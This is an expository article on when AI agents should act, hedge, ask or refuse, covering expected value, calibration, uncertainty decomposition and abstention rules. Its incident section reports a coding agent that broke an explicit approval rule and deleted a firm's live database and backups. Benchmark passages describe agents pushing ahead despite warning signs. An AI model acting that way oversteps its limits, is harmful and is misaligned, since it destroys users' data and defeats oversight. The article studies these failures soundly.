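# When probability estimates are not enough to decide whether an AI should abstain

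## The choice between acting, hedging, asking and refusing

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, abstention means withholding an answer or action that a system could have given or taken. Early work on abstention dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and can decline to label uncertain ones. Abstention has become a more pressing subject with AI agents, systems built on large language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, because an agent can move money or delete files by mistake. But an agent that abstains needlessly leaves work undone. Most methods for deciding when to abstain start from probability estimates. This is sensible when the estimates cover the right possibilities, but much less so when they leave out something important.

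### An unfamiliar installation

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an agent to update the database behind the hospital's drug-dispensing cabinets. The agent has the update file, the vendor's manual and permission to write to the database. The version number matches the manual, but the tables have odd names, and a background process is running that the manual does not mention. Nothing has failed yet. The agent still has to do something, even if it only sends a message and stops.

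The AI can respond in four ways. It can proceed, which here means updating every cabinet at once. It can hedge, which means acting in a limited, qualified or reversible way so that a mistake does less harm. Here it would update one cabinet, watch the result, and keep a saved copy of the database to roll back to. It can ask, which is one way of seeking information before choosing. Here it would ask a hospital engineer who knows the installation. Or it can refuse, leaving the database as it is and reporting why.

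Researchers who build agents use similar sets of options but divide them differently. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small controller that chooses, at each turn, among asking the user, searching without changing anything, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. Refusal is not one of its options. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) divides asking by where the answer lies. The agent asks the user when the request is ambiguous, and checks the world if doubt remains after the ambiguity is resolved. The pharmacist's request is clear enough and the doubt concerns the installation, so the engineer is a better person to ask than the pharmacist.

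Agents often choose badly between acting and holding back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and abstaining right in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right. Across 17 models available by May 2026, scores averaged 80.6% on the tasks where the agent should act and 59.1% on those where it should abstain. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Several models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

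In the tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the sign. Those agents had the relevant information and went ahead anyway, so not all of these failures come from a lack of foresight. The benchmark counts both requests for clarification and outright refusals as abstention, and gives no credit to an agent that acts while voicing doubts. Hedging also depends on what the agent does, so an agent that makes a full update and attaches a note of concern has not hedged.

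### Payoffs and expected value

To compare the four responses, the agent must consider how each might turn out. A state is a condition outside the agent's control that affects the result of its action. The state space is the list of states to which a model assigns probabilities. The table below gives the payoff, in points, for each response in each of three states. All the figures are hypothetical.

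| Response | Routine | Documented fault | Unlisted mechanism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 10 | −40 | −1000 |
| Hedge (staged trial with rollback) | 6 | 0 | −30 |
| Ask, then take the best action | 7 | −3 | −5 |
| Refuse | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the routine state, the installation works as the manual describes, despite its odd names, and a full update earns 10 points. In the second state, it has a defect that the vendor has documented. The update duplicates stock records, and staff spend days correcting them. In the third state, the background process copies dose limits to the cabinets, and the update changes the format that the process expects, so the cabinets begin to release wrong doses.

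The staged trial scores lower than a full update when nothing goes wrong, because it is slower. It avoids the loss from the documented fault, since the agent can roll the database back. It still loses 30 points under the unlisted mechanism, because a rollback restores records but cannot recall a dose that the trial cabinet has already released. Refusing loses 2 points in every state, because the hospital keeps using an old database.

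Asking subtracts 3 points from the payoff for the delay and the engineer's time. The answer reveals the state, and the agent then takes the best remaining action: it proceeds in the routine state (10 − 3 = 7), runs the staged trial if there is a documented fault (0 − 3 = −3), and refuses under the unlisted mechanism (−2 − 3 = −5). This assumes the engineer knows the state and reports it correctly, which is optimistic, especially for the unlisted mechanism.

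Tests don't usually score agents on a scale like this one, which runs from 10 down to −1000. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that task-completion scores give agents an incentive to proceed even when they lack the information or authority to do so safely. They call this incentive compliance bias. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders for web agents give a score of zero both for leaking someone's credit card details and for abstaining. Under such a grader, the −2 for refusing and the −1000 for proceeding would both become 0, so an agent could never score lower by proceeding than by refusing.

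Now take a model that contains only the first two states. It has a probability distribution over them, meaning a set of numbers, none of them negative, that add up to one: 0.95 for routine and 0.05 for the documented fault. The expected value of a response is its payoff in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, summed over the states. In the notation of Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, where p(S<sub>j</sub>) is the probability of state j and u(O<sub>ij</sub>) is the utility of the outcome that action i has in that state,

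EU(A<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> p(S<sub>j</sub>) · u(O<sub>ij</sub>).

With the points standing in for utilities, the four responses come out as follows:

- Proceed: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 7.5
- Ask: 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × (−3) = 6.5
- Staged trial: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7
- Refuse: 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−2) = −2

Proceeding has the highest expected value, so the model proceeds.

The rule itself is not reckless, since it favors asking over proceeding once the probability of the documented fault rises above 7.5%, and the staged trial over asking above 25%. But it never favors refusing, whatever the two probabilities are, because the staged trial does better in both of the listed states. Refusing is the best response only in the state that the list omits.

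Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, set out two kinds of argument for following expected value. One appeals to repetition: over a very long run of similar, independent choices, the average gain comes close to the expected value. The more prominent kind rests on theorems about consistency. If a person's ranking of options meets certain conditions (for instance, anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C), it matches a ranking by expected value for some set of probabilities and utilities. Both arguments take the list of states as given, so an agent could satisfy every consistency condition and still proceed with the update.

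The rule is also used in practice. *Agents' Last Doubt* describes a controller that scores each option by its probability of success, minus a weighted interaction cost, minus a weighted probability of a critical error. To get training data, Liu and colleagues copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted option from each copy, and let the agent finish the task. This gave them 3,115 outcomes, including those of options the agent would not have taken. Adding the controller raised one agent's overall score by up to 0.0575. But the designers fixed the kinds of outcome in advance. They defined a critical error as an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorization. The pharmacist authorized the hospital update, so wrong doses would not count as a critical error.

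### Calibration

One test of the 0.95 figure is calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a fraction p of all the predictions a system makes with confidence p are correct. If the dispensing model is calibrated, 95% of the installations to which it gives a 0.95 probability of being routine are routine.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell an odd-looking installation from an ordinary one, which the agent needs to do here. If 95% of installations are routine, a model that gives every installation a 0.95 probability of being routine is perfectly calibrated. Forecasters therefore also want probabilities that separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

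Confidence can also be calibrated for each step of a task but not for the task as a whole. A software update consists of many steps, and multiplying the agent's confidence in each can give the wrong probability that the whole update succeeds. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a task of two steps, both of which must succeed. Suppose one fair coin decides both steps, so that a confidence of one half is calibrated for each and the product is one quarter. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The agent's confidence in each step is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Software updates seem especially prone to this problem, because one wrong assumption about the installation can spoil every later step.

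A model is calibrated and discriminating only with respect to the cases and categories used to check it. If none of the earlier installations had the hidden mechanism, a perfect record on them gives the agent no reason to revise its estimate of 0.95.

### The missing state

Decision theorists normally require the states in a table to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning exactly one of them is true. The two-state model appears to meet this requirement because its probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05, add up to one, but that also leaves no probability for any other possibility.

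Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made this kind of table standard, wanted states to include everything that might be relevant to the person choosing. He called a problem specified in that much detail a "grand world" problem, but nobody can write one out. Thoma gives the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat, using a table with one state in which the boat is seaworthy and one in which it is not. Thoma calls this table hopelessly underspecified because it leaves out, among much else, whether the money will last. People instead solve "small world" problems, which lump many possibilities together. The philosopher James Joyce has proposed that for this to be rational, the person must be justified in believing that the small problem has the same solution as the grand one would.

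This test is reasonable but hard for the dispensing agent to apply. To pass it, the agent would need reason to think that whatever it has left out would not change its choice. The odd table names and the unexplained process seem to suggest that something left out would change it, but the calculation can use them only as evidence for one of the two listed states.

Steele and Stefánsson call this predicament limited awareness. Their example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist's table has two states, with a credence of 0.9 that the moth eats the cactus and 0.1 that it does not. The table omits the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. When Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, it did wipe out the cactus. That success does not show that the table was complete, since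 some other pest controls imported there ended badly.

On their definition, someone is aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This is useful for thinking about language models because it makes awareness depend on the possibilities a model is working with when it chooses. A model may be able to describe a process that copies dose limits between systems if someone asks about one, and still not include it among the states when deciding about this update.

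A real incident in April 2026 had some of the same features. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and the firm later recovered the data. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds, from Crane's account, that the agent had been working in a staging environment, where changes are tested away from the live system, and that it used an access token that was intended for a limited function but had broad permissions. A token that allows far more than its purpose suggests is a good example of an unlisted mechanism.

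A gap in the agent's state space can explain only part of what happened, because the agent also broke an explicit rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval. It later wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution, which are two of the four responses above. But what a model writes after the event is weak evidence of which possibilities it had considered beforehand.

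*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) derives the list of states that Savage's framework assumes. It starts from actions described in a simple language and constructs the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from the agent's choices among those descriptions. Presumably the difficulty then lies in choosing the language, since mechanisms that the descriptions cannot distinguish will not get separate states.

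In the dispensing example, the reader can see the third column but the agent's model doesn't include it, so the agent's mistake looks easier to avoid than it is. Anyone who sees −1000 in the table will want to ask the engineer, or at least run the staged trial. But naming the state already removes part of the difficulty, and filling in its payoffs removes more, because they show how bad proceeding would be and how much of the damage a rollback could contain. An agent that has not thought of the mechanism has only two states, a calibrated probability of 0.95, and an installation that looks slightly wrong.

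Machine learning usually approaches such cases by estimating two kinds of uncertainty, one attributed to chance or ambiguity in the data and the other to the model's lack of knowledge. Policy analysts and engineers have developed other methods for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Both approaches can help an agent choose among proceeding, hedging, asking and refusing. What should guide that choice when the state space may be incomplete?

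## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is attributed to the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Someone about to toss a fair coin faces aleatoric uncertainty, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one. If the coin may be bent and nobody has tossed it yet, there is epistemic uncertainty too, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it.

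*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea that total uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts to work on modelling by Hora in 1996 and by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009. Machine learning researchers adopted the distinction in the 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) became the standard introduction, and gives safety requirements as one reason for wanting the distinction.

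The usual advice is to hedge or abstain when uncertainty is aleatoric, because further study would not resolve ambiguity in the data, and to gather more knowledge first when it is epistemic. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes the two estimates as useful if they support different decisions. It treats persistent ambiguity as a reason for review, abstention or a prediction that allows for the ambiguity.

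In the hospital example, suppose one installation in twenty has the documented fault, and nothing in the update file or the manual shows which ones do. Following the usual advice, the agent would run the staged trial. If instead the model has data on very few installations with table names like these, the agent would inspect the tables or ask the engineer. To follow this advice, the agent must be able to tell the two situations apart.

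### Splitting the entropy

The most common method starts from an ensemble, a set of models that developers train on the same task but that differ in, say, their random starting values. Suppose there are M members, and member m gives outcome y the probability q<sub>m</sub>(y). The ensemble's prediction is the average of these, q̄(y). Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H(q) = −Σ<sub>y</sub> q(y) log<sub>2</sub> q(y).

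It is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. To split the entropy of the average prediction, write the first q̄ as an average over members, then replace −log q̄ with −log q<sub>m</sub> + log(q<sub>m</sub>/q̄):

H(q̄) = −(1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> q<sub>m</sub>(y) log<sub>2</sub> q̄(y)

= (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> H(q<sub>m</sub>) + (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> q<sub>m</sub>(y) log<sub>2</sub> [q<sub>m</sub>(y) / q̄(y)].

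The term to the left of the plus sign, the average entropy of the members, is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The term on the right measures how far the members' predictions are from their average. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which is how much one would expect to learn about the outcome from being told which member to believe. Researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

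Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the split follows directly from the chain rule of entropy. It therefore holds for any set of models, good or bad, and the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are an interpretation added to the algebra.

Take two members that each give a probability that the installation is routine:

| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Average entropy, read as aleatoric | Mutual information, read as epistemic |
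|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In both of the top rows, the average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. When each member gives 0.5, the predictions agree, and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. When one gives 0 and the other 1, each prediction is certain but the two conflict, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The split seems to capture a difference between these cases that a single number would not show.

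The bottom row is more troubling because the calculation gives the same result whether or not the installation is routine. Both members are nearly certain, and the total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, all of it counted as aleatoric. If both members are wrong in the same way, the epistemic score is still zero. This can happen on novel inputs because the members learned from the same data.

The size of the ensemble also limits the epistemic estimate. With M members, mutual information cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> M, so an ensemble of two can show at most 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even on a question with a thousand possible answers. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies such limits and connects them to "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which the estimate falls although the model still lacks information. It cites Fellaji and Pennerath,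 who found in 2024 that the epistemic estimate became small as models grew, even with limited training data.

The split also doesn't change an expected-value calculation. If both members give 0.95, the total uncertainty is 0.286 bits, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.90 and the other 1.00, the total is the same, but 0.052 bits of it are epistemic. The average probability is 0.95 in both cases, so proceeding still scores 7.5 and asking 6.5. The distinction affects the agent's choice only if the designers add a rule that uses it.

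### One belief, opposite ratings

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too limited for agents that talk to users, and that the definitions of these terms conflict even in toy examples.

In the middle row of the table, for example, a model has narrowed the probability of some event to two candidates, 0 and 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among plausible models rate this belief as maximally uncertain. Others define it by how many models remain plausible, and they rate the belief as close to minimally uncertain, because only two candidates are left out of a continuum. For them the maximum is a uniform belief, in which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Still others measure how far the input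 lies from the training data, so they cannot rate the belief without knowing what the data were.

Alamri and colleagues calculate that total uncertainty is 1 bit for both beliefs, but mutual information is 1 bit for the two-candidate belief and only about 0.28 bits for the uniform one. An agent that seeks information whenever mutual information is high would therefore be more inclined to ask after narrowing the field to two possibilities than when it had no idea. This is defensible because one good question could settle the two-candidate case, but it makes mutual information a strange measure of ignorance.

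Replacing mutual information with variance doesn't solve the problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) makes this replacement and lists properties that mutual information lacks, such as being largest under complete ignorance. But in this example, the variance of the probability is 1/4 for the two-candidate belief and 1/12 for the uniform one, so the two-candidate belief still scores higher.

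### Bias that passes for noise

Kirchhof and colleagues' next objection concerns model bias, the error that remains when a model is too simple for its task. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will miss however much data is added, and a model limited to straight lines will report wide uncertainty. Some researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better model could. The label matters in practice because someone who mistakes the error for noise has no reason to try a curve.

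Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that the standard estimates put this error on the aleatoric side. Their argument is easiest to follow when the model predicts a number. Suppose the true value is f(x) plus noise with variance σ²(x), and the model predicts f̂(x). The average squared error at x is then

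E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x).

A network that learns the noise variance from its own errors learns the true noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the network estimates a noise variance of 0.10, ten times the true value. If every member of the ensemble is off by the same 0.3, their predictions are the same, and the epistemic estimate is zero.

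Jiménez and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset that is wavy and almost noiseless on the left, and smooth and noisy on the right. A good estimator should assign high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty to the left side, where the function is hard to learn. Their ensemble did the reverse because it had smoothed over the waves, partly as a result of regularization, the standard practice of penalizing complicated fits. Regularization can cause this smoothing even when the network is flexible enough to represent the true function.

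The same paper lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty: a model class that is too narrow, bias from training, the particular sample of data, randomness in the training procedure, and a change in the data between training and use. Many methods capture only the randomness in training. In the hospital example, the members' disagreement might come almost entirely from their random starting values.

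Alamri and colleagues ran a related experiment on a classification task for which they knew the true probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than they should have been, and more data would not have helped. Wider networks removed the excess uncertainty, so defining aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains with more data would have misclassified it as noise.

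They also found that more data can raise uncertainty. A flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and it became less certain and more accurate as the examples accumulated. So a change in reported uncertainty does not show whether a model has got better or worse.

Large language models have a version of this problem. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) defines a calibrated model's epistemic uncertainty as the information in the context about the next token (roughly, the next word) that the model fails to capture. It then divides this uncertainty into a part that an ensemble can detect through disagreement among its members and a part that it can't, because all the members miss the same information.

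### What a question can change

The most important objection to this distinction for agents is that they can ask for missing information. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. As the question stands, the uncertainty is irreducible, because release dates differ between countries and no amount of training would reveal which country the user means. But the chatbot can ask, and a one-word reply would remove the uncertainty, so it is unclear whether to call it aleatoric or epistemic.

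Uncertainty that a reply could reduce can reasonably be called aleatoric if the conversation so far is held fixed and the reply is treated as creating a new input with less of it. It can also reasonably be called epistemic if the possible reply counts as obtainable knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers choose the label to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

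In the hospital update, the engineer may know which installations have the documented fault, even if the agent cannot improve on its 5% estimate with the information it has. An agent that took "aleatoric" to mean "nothing can be learned" would follow the usual advice and hedge, without thinking to ask the engineer.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that mutual information can class all the uncertainty in a case as epistemic even though no amount of training data reduces it. In Young's account, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the kind of information one can acquire. More samples of the same sort reduce some epistemic uncertainty, but some can be reduced only by getting information in a different way. The background process in the hospital seems to be an example of the latter. If the vendor's records never mention such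 processes, more records will not explain this one, but asking the engineer might.

For conversational systems, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse the usual advice. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, they treat uncertainty about the user's input as aleatoric and a reason to ask for clarification, and uncertainty about facts as epistemic and a reason to abstain. Their method samples several answers from a language model and shows them to the same model, which then decides whether to clarify, abstain or answer. This improved accuracy on ambiguous questions across six models, which by default rarely clarified or abstained, but deciding between clarifying and abstaining remained difficult.

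A simpler approach drops the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and asks the model about the uncertainty that a clarifying question could resolve. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores how much the request leaves unspecified, from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. If the score for the request exceeds a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. This approach suits an ambiguous request better than the hospital update, where the uncertainty is not about the request.

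### Estimates that rise and fall together

The estimates might still work well enough to use even if the definitions conflict. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented 19 methods and split the entropy as above for the 12 that produce a spread of predictions. They compared the two estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

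On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99. Kirchhof and colleagues later gave the range as 0.8 to 0.999. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the correlation was at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12 methods. An agent with two estimates this closely correlated would seldom find one high and the other low, so it would have little basis for choosing between hedging and gathering knowledge.

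Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so the model has fewer examples of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable part is at most 0.45. They also found that an ordinary classifier's entropy had a correlation of only 0.15 with a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The high correlations therefore result from the decomposition, and two separately built estimates can be less correlated.

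The distance measure was the best at spotting corrupted images, but it was also the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had trained on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level up. No method's estimates closely matched how much human annotators disagreed about each image, with almost all the correlations falling between 0.37 and 0.46.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty seemed to add little to abstention. Mucsányi and colleagues let each method decline the images it was most uncertain about and measured accuracy on the rest. Nearly all the methods did well, and only a few beat an ordinary classifier with a single uncertainty score. On ImageNet, the uncertainty scores still separated right answers from wrong ones when heavy corruption cut accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell. This is good evidence that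 one total score can guide abstention when image quality drops, but weaker evidence that it can do so after the hospital update, because a blurred photograph of a dog still belongs to a class on the model's list.

These tests used classifiers trained to convergence, mostly on large datasets, and the estimates might behave differently with less data. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a separate 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain real ambiguity. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no universally accepted definition of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They have released 13 datasets with known answers so that researchers can check estimates directly.

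### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute much of this confusion to the use of two words for too many quantities. Researchers want to describe four quantities that can vary separately: how uncertain a model is, how much of that uncertainty new data would remove, how well the model predicts, and how variable the data are.

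They propose starting from the decision by choosing a loss that reflects what matters and finding the action with the lowest expected loss. They treat that lowest expected loss as the uncertainty. It equals the variance under squared error and the entropy under the standard scoring rule for probabilities. The reducible part is the amount by which more data is expected to lower it, which depends on how the model learns and which data it will get.

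In the hospital table, we can take the loss to be regret, the gap between what an action yields in a state and what the best action would have yielded there. In the two-state model, proceeding has no regret if the installation is routine and a regret of 40 points if it has the documented fault, because a staged trial would have scored 0 instead of −40. At a fault probability of 0.05, the expected regret is 2 points. This is less than the 3 points lost by asking, so the agent proceeds. The entropy of 0.286 bits can't settle this choice because it doesn't account for how many points a mistake would lose.

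On this view, mutual information estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and the estimate is sometimes poor. For an untossed coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible, it is 0.28 bits. The next toss starts with one bit of uncertainty, and endless tossing would remove none of it if the coin is fair but all of it if the coin always lands heads. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in models simple enough to calculate exactly, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The errors were large at first and shrank as the data accumulated, so the estimate is least accurate when the model has seen little data, which is when an agent most needs it.

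Mutual information has nevertheless been useful for choosing which examples to label next, often more so than total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest this is because it better tracks what the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters. The next observation also matters to an agent deciding whether to ask one question, which modestly favours using mutual information there.

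But their measure is computed from the model's own beliefs. The 2 points of expected regret come from a table with two columns, so a mechanism missing from the table adds nothing to them. They stress that a model's uncertainty is not enough to show whether to trust the model, and that an outside check is needed. In the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando propose adding a separate "domain" uncertainty about whether an input is valid for the model. For the dispensing agent, that would mean scoring how unusual the installation looks as well as how likely it is to be routine.

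### The case for keeping the distinction

Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the terms. In a section that argues against their own position, they agree that the words convey the rough intention behind a method and that the distinction remains important in training, particularly for choosing which data to label. They ask only that people who use the terms define them and say what the estimates are for.

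Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier offered a stronger defence in 2026. As Alamri and colleagues summarize it, the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is sound once someone has stated what may change, such as the data, the input features or the class of models. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. This seems right, and it answers the Harry Potter puzzle, because uncertainty about the missing country is reducible if the chatbot can ask and irreducible otherwise. But a designer must list the ways the agent can learn more before either label can guide a choice.

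*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* trains the two uncertainty estimates along separate paths, one to predict the model's errors and the other to predict ambiguity in the labels. Across five benchmarks, this substantially lowered the correlation between the estimates without hurting predictions. But the method needs existing records of how ambiguous each example is, and few hospitals keep such records for database updates.

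The best evidence that people would act on the distinction comes from *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 136 US clinicians with authority to prescribe. The survey described an AI agent that passes a prescribing decision to a clinician. In one scenario, the case was ambiguous, with several treatments supported by evidence. In the other, the agent had seen too few similar cases. The clinicians did not see the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

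| What the agent should show | Ambiguous case (aleatoric) | Unfamiliar case (epistemic) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A summary of competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no recommendation (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Preference for abstention roughly tripled in the unfamiliar case but still fell short of a majority, and 59.8% of respondents thought the two scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. The design is based on the concern that a recommendation from an agent outside its experience could mislead a clinician who tends to defer to it. Abstaining also leaves the decision with someone who can examine the patient, so it is compatible with the older advice to gather knowledge when the model lacks it.

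LaRocco and colleagues told the clinicians which kind of uncertainty each case involved, but the dispensing agent would have to work that out for itself. If every member of its ensemble gave a probability of 0.99, the entropy split would classify the small remaining uncertainty as aleatoric.

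## Abstention rules based on probability estimates

An agent with an uncertainty estimate still needs a rule for using it to decide whether to act or abstain. Most rules compare a probability with a threshold. They differ in how the designer sets the threshold and what the designer can then guarantee about errors.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p<sub>max</sub>(x) be the probability of the likeliest answer to input x. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p<sub>max</sub>(x), the probability that it is wrong, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Answering is at least as good when 1 − p<sub>max</sub>(x) ≤ c, which rearranges to

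p<sub>max</sub>(x) ≥ 1 − c.

If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining cannot help if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

Given the true probabilities, no rule has a lower expected loss than Chow's. But *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) points out that Chow assumed a known joint distribution of inputs and answers, which designers almost never have. If the probabilities are estimated but calibrated, Chow's rule still has the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses only the system's confidence, and on average at most a fraction c of the answers the system gives are wrong.

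In the hospital example, suppose the agent can only proceed or refuse, and its model contains only the two listed states. Compared with the best result of 10 points, wrongly proceeding (−40) loses 50 points and refusing (−2) loses 12. So c is 12/50, or 0.24, and the agent should proceed if it is at least 76% sure that the installation is routine, which means it proceeds at 95%.

If every departure from routine were as harmful as the wrong doses, an error would lose 1,010 points. The threshold would rise to about 98.8%, so the agent would refuse at the same 95% probability. The rule therefore depends on an estimate of how bad an error can be, and that estimate can leave out the same mechanism that the probabilities leave out.

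### Selective prediction

Designers often find it hard to put a number on how bad it is to abstain. In selective prediction, they set a target instead. The system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Designers can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk.

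Take 100 inputs and a calibrated system that is 98% sure of its answer to 50 of them, 90% sure on 30 and 60% sure on the remaining 20. The expected errors in the three groups are 1, 3 and 8. Lowering the threshold adds one group at a time:

| Inputs answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost if abstaining costs 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The surest 50 | 50% | 1 | 2% | 11 |
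| The surest 80 | 80% | 4 | 5% | 8 |
| All 100 | 100% | 12 | 12% | 12 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and Chow's rule corresponds to one point on it. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 80% confidence, so the system answers 80 inputs, matching the row with the lowest loss.

The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so halving every confidence score would ruin the system's calibration but leave the curve unchanged. Calibration alone does not produce a useful ranking.

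Suppose a designer fixes a threshold in advance and tests it on fresh labelled cases, and the system answers 200 of them without an error. The designer can then state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below about 1.5%, provided the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The bound applies only to the average over the cases the system answers. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2021 result by Jones and colleagues that abstaining can improve overall accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between social groups.

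### Ambiguity and novelty rejection

Machine learning researchers also call abstention "rejection", and they distinguish two reasons for it. In ambiguity rejection, a system abstains on inputs near the boundary between two answers, where either could be right. In novelty rejection, it abstains on inputs unlike its training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a medical model that makes no predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

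Chow's rule and the confidence threshold above perform ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection needs a different score, such as an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training. The two scores can disagree. For example, the dispensing model's 95% suggests little ambiguity, but a novelty score might flag the odd table names.

Novelty rejection controls only the rate of false alarms. If the designer sets the threshold to reject 5% of ordinary test inputs, it will reject about 5% of ordinary inputs in future. The designer can't set a similar limit on the share of novel inputs that get through, because that would require a distribution of novel inputs, which nobody has.

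### Conformal prediction

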